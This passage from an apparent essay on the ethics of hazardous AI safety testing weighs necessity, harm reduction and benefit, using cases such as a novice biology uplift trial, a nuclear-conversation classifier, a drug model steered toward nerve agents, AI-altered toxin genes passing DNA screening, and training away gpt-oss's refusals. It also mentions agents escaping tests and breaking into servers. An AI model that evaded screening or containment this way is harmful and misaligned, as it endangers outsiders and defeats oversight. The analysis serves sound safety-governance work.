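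Researchers have been unable to check the assumption behind all of these methods, that results from glasses, adult nudity or internal activity predict results with real abuse images. Mai and colleagues suggest that authorised organisations could use the British scheme to check it by repeating such tests on the real material. This may be the best use of the scheme. A few approved testers could find out which stand-ins are reliable and publish the error rates without releasing any images, and developers everywhere could then use those stand-ins without producing anything illegal. If no stand-in proved reliable, developers would have to stop treating good scores on them as evidence that a model is safe.

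## Necessity: whether safer methods would answer the same question

Researchers who create a hazard should explain why no safer method would work. The second condition in *The Nuremberg Code* requires an experiment's results to be "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". A study can fail this necessity test even if its benefits far exceed its risks, because it exposes people to danger for knowledge that a safer method could have produced.

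The Nuremberg judges meant their condition for experimental subjects, but Lipsitch and Galvani applied it to the flu experiments in ferrets, where most of the people at risk were outsiders. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, Lipsitch and his co-authors accept that the medical codes concern human subjects, but argue that the reasons behind them cover risky research in general. This seems right, since someone who never volunteered has at least as strong a claim as a volunteer to be spared pointless danger.

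### The same question or the same benefit

At the time, the US health department funded such experiments only if no feasible safer method could address "the same scientific question". Lipsitch and Galvani interpreted the Nuremberg condition more broadly and asked whether safer research could bring the same benefit to public health.

Whether safer methods are enough depends largely on how the research question is worded. To learn which mutations let a particular bird flu strain spread between ferrets, scientists have to make it spread between ferrets. But if the purpose is better vaccines or earlier warning, they can compare the genes of bird and human viruses, study single proteins, use viruses that cannot replicate, or experiment on seasonal strains to which people already have some immunity. Lipsitch and Galvani concede that a full understanding of transmission will eventually require work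 with intact viruses.

Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, argues that almost any experiment can pass the narrowly worded test, which the US kept in its 2017 policy, because changing the method nearly always changes the question slightly. The US government's analysis of benefits found gain-of-function research uniquely useful for only 9 of 24 scientific and public health goals for influenza, and 3 of 13 for coronaviruses. The broader test would therefore favour safer methods for most of these goals, but not all.

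AI researchers could pass the narrow test just as easily. Only one experiment can show whether a particular model, without its safeguards, will write working instructions for a particular weapon, but several can help a company decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards. A reviewer should start from that decision, because otherwise researchers can make any study count as necessary by defining its question narrowly enough. The test can also be too broad, because a critic can always name an unrelated project that would do more good for the money, so a fair comparison covers only methods that would inform the same decision in time to affect it.

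Safer methods are rarely exactly as good, so the comparison has to be about the difference. If *B* is a study's expected benefit and *R* its expected harm, the hazardous version is preferable only if

*B*(hazardous) − *B*(safer) > *R*(hazardous) − *R*(safer)

A hazardous test should be judged by how much more it would achieve than a safer one. If it would prevent 100 injuries and a harmless test would prevent 95, preventing the other five has to be worth the hazard. Nobody can estimate these numbers reliably for an AI test, but the comparison still rules out the common argument that a topic's importance favours the hazardous study, when a safer one would serve the topic nearly as well. As with challenge trials, even the better design may be too dangerous to allow.

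### Replacement, reduction and refinement

Animal researchers have a routine for testing necessity. In 1959 two British scientists, William Russell and Rex Burch, proposed three principles that now underlie European law on animal experiments. *Toward a common interpretation of the 3Rs principles in animal research* (Lauwereyns, Bajramovic and colleagues, 2024) quotes their original definitions. Replacement means using insentient material instead of conscious animals. Reduction means using fewer animals to get information "of a given amount and precision". Refinement means making procedures less inhumane for the animals still used. Replacement has priority, and researchers then balance the other two, because using fewer animals can mean that each one suffers more.

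In AI research, the hazard takes the place of the animal:

- Replacement means answering the question without producing the hazard, by using a harmless stand-in task, data that already exist or invented prompts.
- Reduction means producing only as many harmful outputs as a reliable answer requires, and stopping once the question is answered.
- Refinement means making the remaining outputs less dangerous, through isolated machines, automatic grading or answers that stop partway.

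Reduction works differently for AI, however. Halving the number of animals in an experiment roughly halves the harm, but one accurate set of weapons instructions can do nearly as much damage as fifty similar ones. Replacement and refinement therefore matter more for dangerous information. Reduction helps most when each extra output adds harm, as when a labeller has to read another abusive passage or an agent gets another chance to escape.

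Stopping a test early can still avoid a lot of unnecessary harmful output. Suppose a developer has decided not to release a model if more than 5% of attacks succeed. If the true rate is 86%, as it was in Anthropic's test without classifiers, ten attacks will usually produce eight or nine successes. If the true rate were 5%, four or more would succeed in only about one in a thousand such tests, so the developer can stop after the fourth success. Showing that a safeguard works takes far more attempts, but most of them fail and produce nothing dangerous.

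Testers can sometimes answer their question with only part of a harmful output. The thirty-token replies in *RedRFT* were enough to show that the target model would produce toxic text, and a tester interested in weapons could likewise ask for one difficult step and leave out the rest. But testing steps separately can overstate what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models that could find the pieces of DNA needed for a design but failed to assemble them in the right order.

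Automatic grading spares people from reading the material, but the grader may need a harmful reference answer, as it did in Anthropic's public test. The grader can also be wrong. The institute uses two AI models to score laboratory instructions out of ten, and a score below five means an essential component is missing. It has also checked selected instructions in a real laboratory after scoring them.

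### A trial with a harmless virus

Suppose a government wants to know whether AI would help an untrained person build a dangerous virus. The most direct experiment would ask untrained people to build one using a laboratory and an AI model, and no ethics committee should approve it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studies the question without that danger.

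The study had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

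The trial replaced a dangerous virus with adeno-associated virus (AAV). Its three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing AAV from DNA that the team supplied. These tasks draw on the skills someone would need to build a virus from its genetic sequence. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, explains that AAV is simpler to make than influenza and naturally unable to replicate on its own. Participants could therefore show a worrying skill without making anything that could start an outbreak.

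Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The largest gap on a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but this narrowly missed statistical significance.

The trial turned out to have too few participants. The team had expected 18.8% to finish without AI and 40.4% with it, and calculated that about 75 people in each group would give a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a rough calculation, it would have needed about 430 people per group for a 90% chance. Using too few participants does not count as reduction in Russell and Burch's sense, because the information is less precise.

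Because the team chose a harmless virus, it could have recruited more people without adding much danger. The obstacle was practical, since the trial cost $1.9 million and four people worked on it for more than a year, according to a post by one of the trial's co-authors (METR, 2026). Researchers can also get more information from the participants they already have. Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps and found the AI group ahead on 21. After seeing how few people finished, the team also designed a pooled analysis, which estimated the AI group's success rate on a typical task at about 1.4 times that of the internet-only group, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but it makes a modest benefit more likely than none. METR adds that including another AI model costs little once participants have arrived, so researchers could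 compare several models with one internet-only group.

The refinements were thorough. Participants had safety training and worked under trained safety officers. An IRB and a biosafety committee approved the protocol, and outside experts considered whether publishing the results would be dangerous. Running the AI models without their safety classifiers was still a hazard. Blocking questions about viruses would have distorted the result, but a classifier that only alerted staff would not have, as in OpenAI's hacking tests. Nine people also left knowing how to do all three core tasks, but ordinary biology courses teach the same skills.

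### When a stand-in misjudges the danger

The main objection to harmless stand-ins is that they may lead testers to misjudge the real danger. Underestimating it could lead a company to release a dangerous model, and overestimating it could keep a useful one from scientists.

Studies of biological uplift give the objection some support. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that non-experts using leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute did not give the number of participants or either group's success rate, and the odds ratio alone does not show how much the success rate rose. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the rate with AI would be about 34%; if 50% had, it would be about 82%.

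CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares this result with the laboratory trial and notes that it shows an improvement in writing instructions, not in producing a virus. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the upper limit of Hong's interval for finishing the core tasks is about three times the odds, barely above the lower limit of the institute's interval. Helping someone write a plan seems to be much easier than helping them carry it out.

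Other studies fit this pattern. Chan and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that, among 57 novices who answered biology questions and did computer-based tasks, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), researchers watched a handful of people attempt a common procedure, too few for a statistical conclusion. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a company trial in which 20 people used either the company's new model or a competitor's to plan how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a bioweapon.

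| Study | Task | People | Result | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work with a harmless virus | 153 | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without | A virus that can't spread |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | A common laboratory procedure | Pilot | Inconclusive | Ordinary laboratory samples |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Questions and computer tasks | 57 | 4.16 times as accurate | Answers of mixed sensitivity |
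| UK AI Security Institute | Writing a virus-recovery protocol | Not given | 4.7 times the odds | Protocols, some feasible |
| Reflection | Planning to reconstruct a dangerous virus | 20 | No significant difference between models | Plans for a dangerous virus |

The last two rows weaken the objection. A written plan for a dangerous virus is also a stand-in, even though it looks more realistic than growing a harmless one, because nobody will carry out the plan to see if it works. Writing the plan tests only the part of the job that AI improves most, and it produces a hazardous document. The laboratory trial was safer and probably a more realistic test of what novices can make.

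The trial was still imperfect and could have overestimated or underestimated the real danger. The team supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one project, both of which make success easier than it would be for an attacker. But METR suggests that a trial may underestimate the danger because people need time to learn to use AI well, and because others may build better tools around a model after its release. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. The models are also now more than a year old.

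The institute's unpublished laboratory studies suggest that AI helps novices more than Hong's trial found. The institute reports that novices can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. In Hong's trial, heavier use did not predict success at growing cells. Without the institute's numbers, it is hard to tell whether differences in tasks, models or participants explain the conflicting results.

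Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a systematic way to check stand-in tasks. Researchers would describe tasks along several dimensions, measure how similar they are, and test whether performance on one predicts performance on similar ones. A stand-in would pass if it explained more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks, in data not used to build the prediction. This is a sensible start but a low bar, because up to three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained. Researchers also could not check the prediction for the most dangerous task without performing that task.

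Vaccaro and colleagues propose comparing people alone, AI alone and people with AI. They measure uplift as the third group's performance divided by the first's, and treat the result as infinite if nobody succeeds without AI. This is meant to flag models that let people do what they otherwise could not, but in a small study it may only reflect chance. If 6.6% of people could succeed unaided, a comparison group of ten would have about an even chance of including none of them. A single success with AI would then make it look as if the model had created a new danger.

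Their advice on null results is more useful. To claim that a model is safe, researchers should set in advance the largest uplift they would tolerate and show that the true effect is below it, not merely fail to find a difference. Reflection acknowledges that its trial was small and contained a significant outlier, yet concludes that neither model gives novices material help. A trial of twenty people can't support that conclusion, and two models could both help a good deal without differing significantly from each other.

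A company can reasonably strengthen its safeguards after a worrying result on a safer stand-in for the real hazard, but it needs more evidence than a reassuring result before relaxing them. If the remaining doubt could change the decision, the company should usually try a better stand-in or a larger sample next. A team that wants to use the real hazard has to explain why doing so would settle the doubt, since a more alarming test doesn't necessarily settle it.

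### Invented prompts for a nuclear classifier

Prompts can also serve as stand-ins. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, on a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency could not share its secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data.

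The work proceeded in these steps:

1. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment.
2. They drew up a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy that allowed them to give it to the company.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Using examples from the agency, it generated hundreds of harmful and harmless test prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results.
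5. The agency checked the scores against the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic used invented prompts for both training and testing.

In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the 300 prompts were harmful and only about 80 were harmless. With so few harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%. A rate that high would matter in use, because most people who mention nuclear weapons do so for harmless reasons.

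The classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of Middle East news when Anthropic tried it on real conversations. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations in groups, then correctly classified these discussions as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic reported that the classifier worked well overall but that real conversations were more complex and surprising than the invented ones.

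This is a good example of replacement, though only a partial one. The agency's staff still spent a year trying to draw dangerous material out of the models, and the company's harmless-looking process depended on what they learned. The arrangement confined that work to people who were already allowed to know the secrets. It also helped that the classifier could learn from questions. A question about a weapon usually reveals much less than a correct answer, so teams that can build a filter from questions alone should not generate the answers.

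### Does real harmful data make better classifiers?

In this debate, "real" data usually means text written by people and "synthetic" data means text generated by machines, but synthetic data can be just as harmful. For *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), 74 open models wrote training examples in pairs, one risky and one harmless but similarly worded, so that the classifier would learn not to judge by alarming words alone. *UniGuard* (2026) acknowledges that such data contain harmful instructions and need careful handling. Replacing users' messages with synthetic ones protects their privacy and may spare labellers some reading, but it does not remove an information hazard.

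The evidence that real data are better comes mainly from work on insults. *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025) compared models trained to rewrite abusive text politely. The model trained on human-written abuse scored 0.481 on a combined measure of quality, and every model trained on synthetic abuse scored lower, by up to 0.159, about a third. The synthetic text was less varied. One AI model used the same swear word more than 15,000 times, more than twice as often as the most common abusive term appeared in the human data.

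Other results are more favourable to synthetic data. *ToxiGAN* (2026) found that carefully guided synthetic examples could be as effective as real labelled ones when real ones were scarce. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) used models to rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan. Of the rewritten posts, 184 still counted as harmful, and test results for these did not differ significantly from results for the originals. But the synthetic posts were close copies of real ones, and the study tested how AI models respond to harmful text, not how well a classifier learns from it.

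These findings are compatible if the problem with synthetic data is a lack of variety. A model asked to write abuse from scratch tends to repeat itself, while one given real examples or careful guidance covers more of what people write. Researchers can therefore often improve synthetic data before they collect more real data.

The stronger case for real data concerns testing. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes an image classifier deliberately trained with correct labels on synthetic pictures and wrong labels on real ones. Anyone who tested it only on synthetic pictures would have missed its poor performance on real ones. This was a contrived worst case, and errors on the two kinds of picture were correlated in other experiments, but it shows that a good score on synthetic data doesn't guarantee good performance on real data. Having people check the synthetic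 examples doesn't solve the problem. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), a majority of annotators correctly judged whether invented comments were harmful in 96% of cases. This shows that people could tell which comments were harmful, but it doesn't show that the comments resembled those a filter would process in use.

A team can sensibly train mostly on synthetic data and keep a small, secure set of real examples for checking. If the classifier does about as well on the real examples as on the synthetic ones, collecting more real material is unnecessary. If it does worse, the team can see which kinds of example are missing and collect or imitate only those. This approach would have suited the nuclear classifier, whose weakness with news stories appeared only in real conversations and could be corrected with harmless examples. The comparisons so far cover insults, hateful posts and ordinary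 pictures, so a team can't cite them as proof that it needs a large store of real weapons instructions.

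## Benefit: what a harmful test must be able to change

A study can pass the necessity test because no safer method would answer its question, yet still be pointless if the answer wouldn't change what anyone does. Medical ethics addresses this with the social value requirement, which allows researchers to put people at risk only if the results could improve health or add important knowledge.

Emanuel, Wendler and Grady (2000), in *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?*, put value first among seven requirements for clinical research, arguing that research resources are limited and that exposing people to harm with no possible benefit to society exploits them. On their account, a study lacks value if it tests a trifling hypothesis, repeats proven results, or examines a treatment that nobody could put into practice, or if its researchers are unlikely to share the findings. The last condition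 matters for AI companies, which keep many test results private. But Emanuel and colleagues did not require journal publication, so a private test can still have value if the people who can fix the problem get the results.

### When knowledge counts as a benefit

Research codes differ on how much value a study needs. The Nuremberg Code makes "fruitful results for the good of society" a condition of any experiment. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code, instead calls for weighing the importance of a study's objective against its risks. Habets, van Delden and Bredenoord (2014), in *The social value of clinical research*, point out that this could allow futile research, since a study with almost no value could pass if its risks were low enough. According to *Vulnerability, social value and the equitable sharing of benefits from research*, a draft revision of the declaration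 mentioned social value, but the drafters removed the passage after complaints that it was vague.

Part of the vagueness concerns whether knowledge is a benefit in itself. Emanuel and colleagues count important knowledge about the human body as a benefit even if it has no immediate use. British rules for ethics committees, which *Solidarity and the ethics of exposing others to risk in medical research* quotes, also accept benefits "for science and society". Habets and colleagues argue instead that nobody should expose people to potential harm only to learn something, and that the value lies in what a new treatment would do for patients. They separately ask how likely the trial is to bring that treatment closer to use.

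In one of their examples, a company tested a new drug for infected foot ulcers in people with diabetes. Resistance to antibiotics was rising, so an alternative would have been valuable. But the trial compared the drug with an antibiotic that nobody had shown to work for mild cases. The two did about equally well, which was little evidence that the new drug worked, so the trial did little to realise the drug's potential value. The US regulator asked for another trial.

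The stricter view suits harmful AI tests better, because the people at risk often never volunteered and the knowledge itself may harm them. But it shouldn't exclude early research. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* counts a study's effects on later studies as part of its social value, and a model with a planted fault may help another team design a better method for finding such faults. This help counts as a benefit if the researchers can say who would use the result and for what.

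### A simple weighing

The expected value of a harmful test can be written as

*qB* − *D* − *rL*

Here *q* is the chance that the result changes a decision, *B* is the harm averted if it does, *D* is the expected harm to participants, *r* is the chance that something escapes or someone misuses it, and *L* is the resulting loss. As in the necessity test, researchers should compare the total with that of the best alternative study. (*B* meant the whole expected benefit there, which is *qB* here.)

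The chance *q* depends on at least three probabilities. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a new model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, an 80% chance that the test would detect this, and a 50% chance that the company would then act. Then *q* is their product, 10%. If the company would release the model unchanged whatever the result, *q* is zero, no matter how important the topic is. A result can also change a decision for the worse, for example by keeping a safe and useful product off the market, and the harm from such mistakes must be subtracted from the benefit.

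The numbers in this table are invented. Harm is measured in injuries of equal seriousness, and the harmless stand-in is assumed to detect a dangerous model 60% of the time instead of 80%.

| Invented case | *q* | *B* | *D* | *r* | *L* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless stand-in | 7.5% | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 74 |
| Harmful test | 10% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.1% | 20,000 | 78 |
| Harmful test, escape twice as likely | 10% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 20,000 | 58 |
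| Harmful test, loss five times as large | 10% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.1% | 100,000 | −2 |

In its first version, the harmful test is slightly better than the alternatives. Doubling the chance of escape makes it worse than the stand-in, and multiplying the loss by five makes it worse than doing nothing. The harmful test beats the stand-in only if *rL*, the chance of escape times the loss, is below 24. The chance of escape must therefore be less than about 1 in 830 if the loss is 20,000, and less than about 1 in 42,000 if the loss is a million.

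Nobody can measure *r* that precisely, as the dispute over the ferret experiments showed. The calculation is more useful in reverse, to work out how unlikely an escape would have to be for the test to be worth running. A reviewer can then ask for evidence that the containment is that good. After the escapes from OpenAI's tests, a developer that puts the odds of an escape at 1 in 830 needs to justify that figure.

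The example also shows a way to increase the benefit without making the test more harmful. If the company made itself 90% likely to act on a bad result, the stand-in's value would rise from 74 to 134, whereas switching to the harmful test adds only 4. The same commitment would also raise the harmful test's value, so this doesn't settle which test to run. But a company should decide what it would do with a bad result before it makes the test more dangerous.

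### Toxic molecules from a drug-discovery model

In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for drugs, to speak at a conference about how such systems could be misused. The company's model for proposing new molecules normally marks down any that are likely to be toxic. The team reversed that preference and steered the search towards nerve agents. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors published the result in 2022.

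In less than six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents, and other known chemical weapons, although the training data did not include these agents. Many of the new molecules had a higher predicted toxicity than known weapons. The team did not make any of them or check whether anyone could.

Some later accounts overstate this. Lu and Lewis, in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, say the model discovered over 40,000 molecules more toxic than the best-known agents, but 40,000 is the number that met the threshold, and their toxicity was only predicted. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* more carefully concludes that the study showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design model but left open whether the molecules would work.

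The risk was probably small. The team withheld details of the method. Ekins recalls in a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, that the Swiss laboratory approved the article before submission and that the journal's editor and reviewers then cut further details. Von Csefalvay (2022) argues in *A different shade of grey* that the molecules would have been of little use to an attacker anyway, because a weapon has to be practical to make, store and spread, known agents are already lethal enough, and existing antidotes would work just as well against new nerve agents.

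The benefit is harder to identify, because the project began with an invitation to give a talk and nobody had named a decision that the result might change. Afterwards the team briefed the White House science office. Filippa Lentzos, one of the co-authors, told Scientific American in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the work "could form a useful springboard for policy development". Ekins lists many talks, a call from the FBI and extensive press coverage. This is good evidence that the work drew attention, but attention prevents harm only if someone acts on it. The clearest change was the company's own promise to restrict access to any models it offered to the public.

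von Csefalvay thinks the finding was obvious to anyone in the field, since a model that can avoid toxicity can also seek it. The criticism lowers both sides of the sum, because publishing something obvious gives attackers little as well. It also overlooks that people can fail to act on an obvious fact if they have never thought about it, and Urbina's team admitted that the thought of misuse had never struck them before the invitation.

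The case for the study is weaker when it is compared with its best alternative. The team could have reversed the model's preference for some harmless property, which would have made the technical point but probably not the headlines. It could also have checked whether the search would find a few weapons already on public lists and then stopped, which would have kept much of the drama without proposing thousands of new candidates. Ekins himself now asks whether the work should have happened, and recommends assessing benefits and risks before starting.

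### Altered toxins and DNA orders

Laboratories buy much of their DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies use software to screen orders, mostly by comparing them with known dangerous sequences. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing for a workshop on AI safety in protein design. According to The Tech (2025), he worked with his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the Nobel laureate David Baker to have AI write altered versions of the gene for ricin, a poison. They sent the sequences to four DNA companies, and virtually all of the sequences passed the screening. A White House biosecurity official who had read their paper advised them not to distribute it.

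Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues spent two years on repairs to the tools that screen nucleic acid orders. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes how they tested the tools on altered versions of many dangerous proteins and found that some tools could not reliably detect them. The makers wrote and deployed patches during the project. Afterwards the tools caught an average of 97% of the altered sequences that computer predictions marked as more likely to work. The study appeared in *Science* in October 2025, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's page about it. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation in Geneva, provides the most sensitive material only on request and in tiers.

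This is the best of the three cases. *q* was high because the decision was specific, whether to change the software, and the people who could make it were on the team. Nobody needed to make a toxin, so the harm to participants was close to zero. Patching before publication also reduced *L*, because much of the weakness was already fixed by the time an attacker could learn of it from the article. The remaining risk comes from the sequences that the tools still miss and from any DNA company that hasn't installed the patches.

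A harmless alternative would have been to add an ordinary protein to the watch list and see whether altered versions of it got through. That could have revealed the weakness, but not how well each patched tool protects against dangerous proteins.

The size of *B* is less certain. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, report that a separate laboratory study with harmless proteins found little sign that current AI tools can make proteins that both work and get past the updated software. When they also tested the screening on altered genes cut into short pieces, two of the four tools did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. These results are good news about the patches but also suggest the original danger may have been smaller than the first test implied.

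Another test of DNA companies did not persuade the people who would have had to act on it. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Khan and Thorat, 2026) describes how the biologist Kevin Esvelt's team, with the FBI's knowledge, placed disguised orders for DNA from ricin and the 1918 flu virus. Most of the companies filled them, but the industry's main association replied that the system had worked as intended. The experiment may still have influenced governments, but a test that the responsible companies can dismiss has a lower *q*. This one also led companies to ship physical DNA.

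### Making an open model as dangerous as possible

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter. Users can train away its refusals, so tests of the released version are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with it. Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI therefore altered the model themselves before the release and described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

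OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. To increase its biological ability, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. To increase its hacking ability, they trained it on security contests that involve breaking into a prepared system. The altered versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other downloadable models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI reported that these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

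The test could inform a clear decision about a release that couldn't be undone, so *B* could have been large. Testing the model with its refusals intact would have been safer but would have missed the danger in question. *q* is harder to judge from outside. OpenAI had postponed the release in July for more safety tests, which suggests that a bad result might have mattered. But a company that has announced a product has strong reasons to go ahead, and because the result supported OpenAI's plan, we can't tell from it how the company would have responded to a bad one.

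Once gpt-oss was public, a leak of the altered versions would have added fairly little risk, because skilled attackers could make their own. If the test had gone badly and OpenAI had withheld the model, the altered versions would have been the most dangerous things it had made in the project. *L* is therefore largest when the test is most useful, so a developer has to plan its security for that outcome before it knows the result.

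Comparing a new model with other open models can also miss increases in risk that build up over many releases. Suppose each release adds 5% to what an attacker could do with the previous one. Every developer could truthfully report that its own model changed little, but after ten releases the total increase would be 63%. Comparing a model with the best one available is the right way to find out what its release adds, but somebody also needs to measure the total against a fixed baseline.

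### Commercial interests and unsupported claims

Companies often profit from the tests they describe as a public service. A good result helps sell a model, and a warning can also attract customers. Ekins says one consequence of the toxic-molecule study was being approached about "collaborations, business ideas". In the DNA study, some authors worked for companies that sell the software or the DNA.

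None of this makes the tests wrong. The DNA study worked because the software makers took part, and outsiders could not have patched their products. But a company's profit doesn't belong in *B*. Similarly, Emanuel and colleagues exclude payments to volunteers from the benefits of a trial, because otherwise researchers could justify any risk by paying more. If an AI company could count its revenue as a benefit, it could justify riskier tests for its more profitable products.

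Alan Wertheimer is more permissive toward commercial research in *The Social Value Requirement Reconsidered* (2014). One standard argument for requiring social value, that public money should not go to worthless studies, has little relevance when a company pays. The other is that worthless studies exploit their subjects, but Wertheimer replies that people who benefit from taking part are not necessarily exploited. David Wendler and Annette Rid examined this argument and still concluded that the requirement should apply to the vast majority of clinical studies.

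Even if Wertheimer is right about medicine, his argument doesn't apply to tests that endanger outsiders. A well-paid tester may gain from a pointless test, but if the agent escapes and breaks into someone's server, the server's owner gains nothing. A private company's tests therefore need social value at least as much as a university's do.

Conflicts of interest also affect the estimates. Emanuel and colleagues warn that researchers' legitimate interests in finishing quickly, winning funding and advancing their careers can distort their judgement without their noticing. An AI developer has a similar reason to overestimate *q* and *B* and underestimate *r*, so someone else should check the figures.

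Critics also complain that researchers assert the benefit without evidence. In an ethics statement, researchers may claim that a study will make AI safer without naming anyone who would use the result. They often lack data to support the claim, too. Vaccaro and colleagues note that red-team reports rarely include measurements of what people could do with ordinary tools such as a search engine, and that the exercises usually stop as soon as harmful content appears. Without a comparison to ordinary tools, nobody can tell how much harm a fix would prevent. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn of "safetywashing", in which developers present ordinary gains in performance as progress on safety.

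Nobody can prove a test's benefit in advance, and researchers can fairly say that demanding proof would stop the exploratory work that finds unexpected dangers. Horvitz's first test, for example, was preparation for a workshop. A reasoned forecast is much easier to give than proof. In 2023, Horvitz's team could have written that DNA companies would change their software if altered sequences got through, and anyone could have checked two years later whether they had. Urbina's team would have found such a forecast harder to write, and trying might have led them to a smaller demonstration.

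Claims of later influence need checking too. In *Beyond Sequence Similarity*, Able, Alexanian and colleagues argue for screening DNA by what it does instead of what it resembles, and the US standards agency NIST lists the article among its publications. Several of the article's authors also wrote the earlier DNA study, so the listing is only partly official uptake of that study.

### Who bears the loss

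An expected value adds everyone's gains and losses together, so it can obscure who gains and who loses. In the invented example, two tests could both score 78 even if one put a small risk on well-paid volunteers and the other put it on a town that has never heard of the company. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled way to balance benefits to society against risks to individuals, and that simply maximising the total is controversial. Lu and Lewis object to the focus on aggregate risks and benefits because they worry it leads governments to concentrate on limiting the worst risks and neglect active investment in the benefits the public wants.

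One reply is that committees and governments have to make such comparisons anyway, and writing out the sum at least lets others criticize its assumptions. This is a good reason to do the sum, but not to rely on it alone. Researchers can list the gains and losses for each group before adding them up, which would show whether outsiders carried most of *rL* and received little of *qB*. Emanuel and colleagues want the groups that bear the burdens of research to be able to benefit from it where possible. A test that mainly helps a company launch a product sooner does not come close to this, but the DNA study does, because better screening protects the same public that a leak would have endangered.

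The sum also gives a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten million people the same weight, *rL*, as the certain death of ten. Some people would accept that, but others would give the catastrophe extra weight because nobody could repair or compensate for a loss on that scale. Making *L* rise faster than the number of victims would add that weight, but someone has to choose how much faster, and the people at risk have a better claim to make that choice than the company running the test.

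## A review standard for research that creates the hazard it studies

A company that runs a dangerous test on its own model usually decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable. IRBs examine only the part that involves human subjects. Several other bodies look at the rest, but most see a test only after it has finished or can only give advice.

### Who reviews this work now

Large AI developers write safety frameworks, which set out what abilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions the company would then take. A developer can cancel any of its own tests, so in principle it has more power than any other reviewer. But the people who could cancel a test also want its result. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, argues that voluntary frameworks cannot determine how much risk society should accept. That is right when people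 outside the company bear the risk, though a framework can still do some good, since many accidents that hurt outsiders also embarrass the company.

State law adds some outside checks. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois was the first to require an annual third-party audit, according to Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*. An annual audit can reveal careless testing, but possibly many months after it happened.

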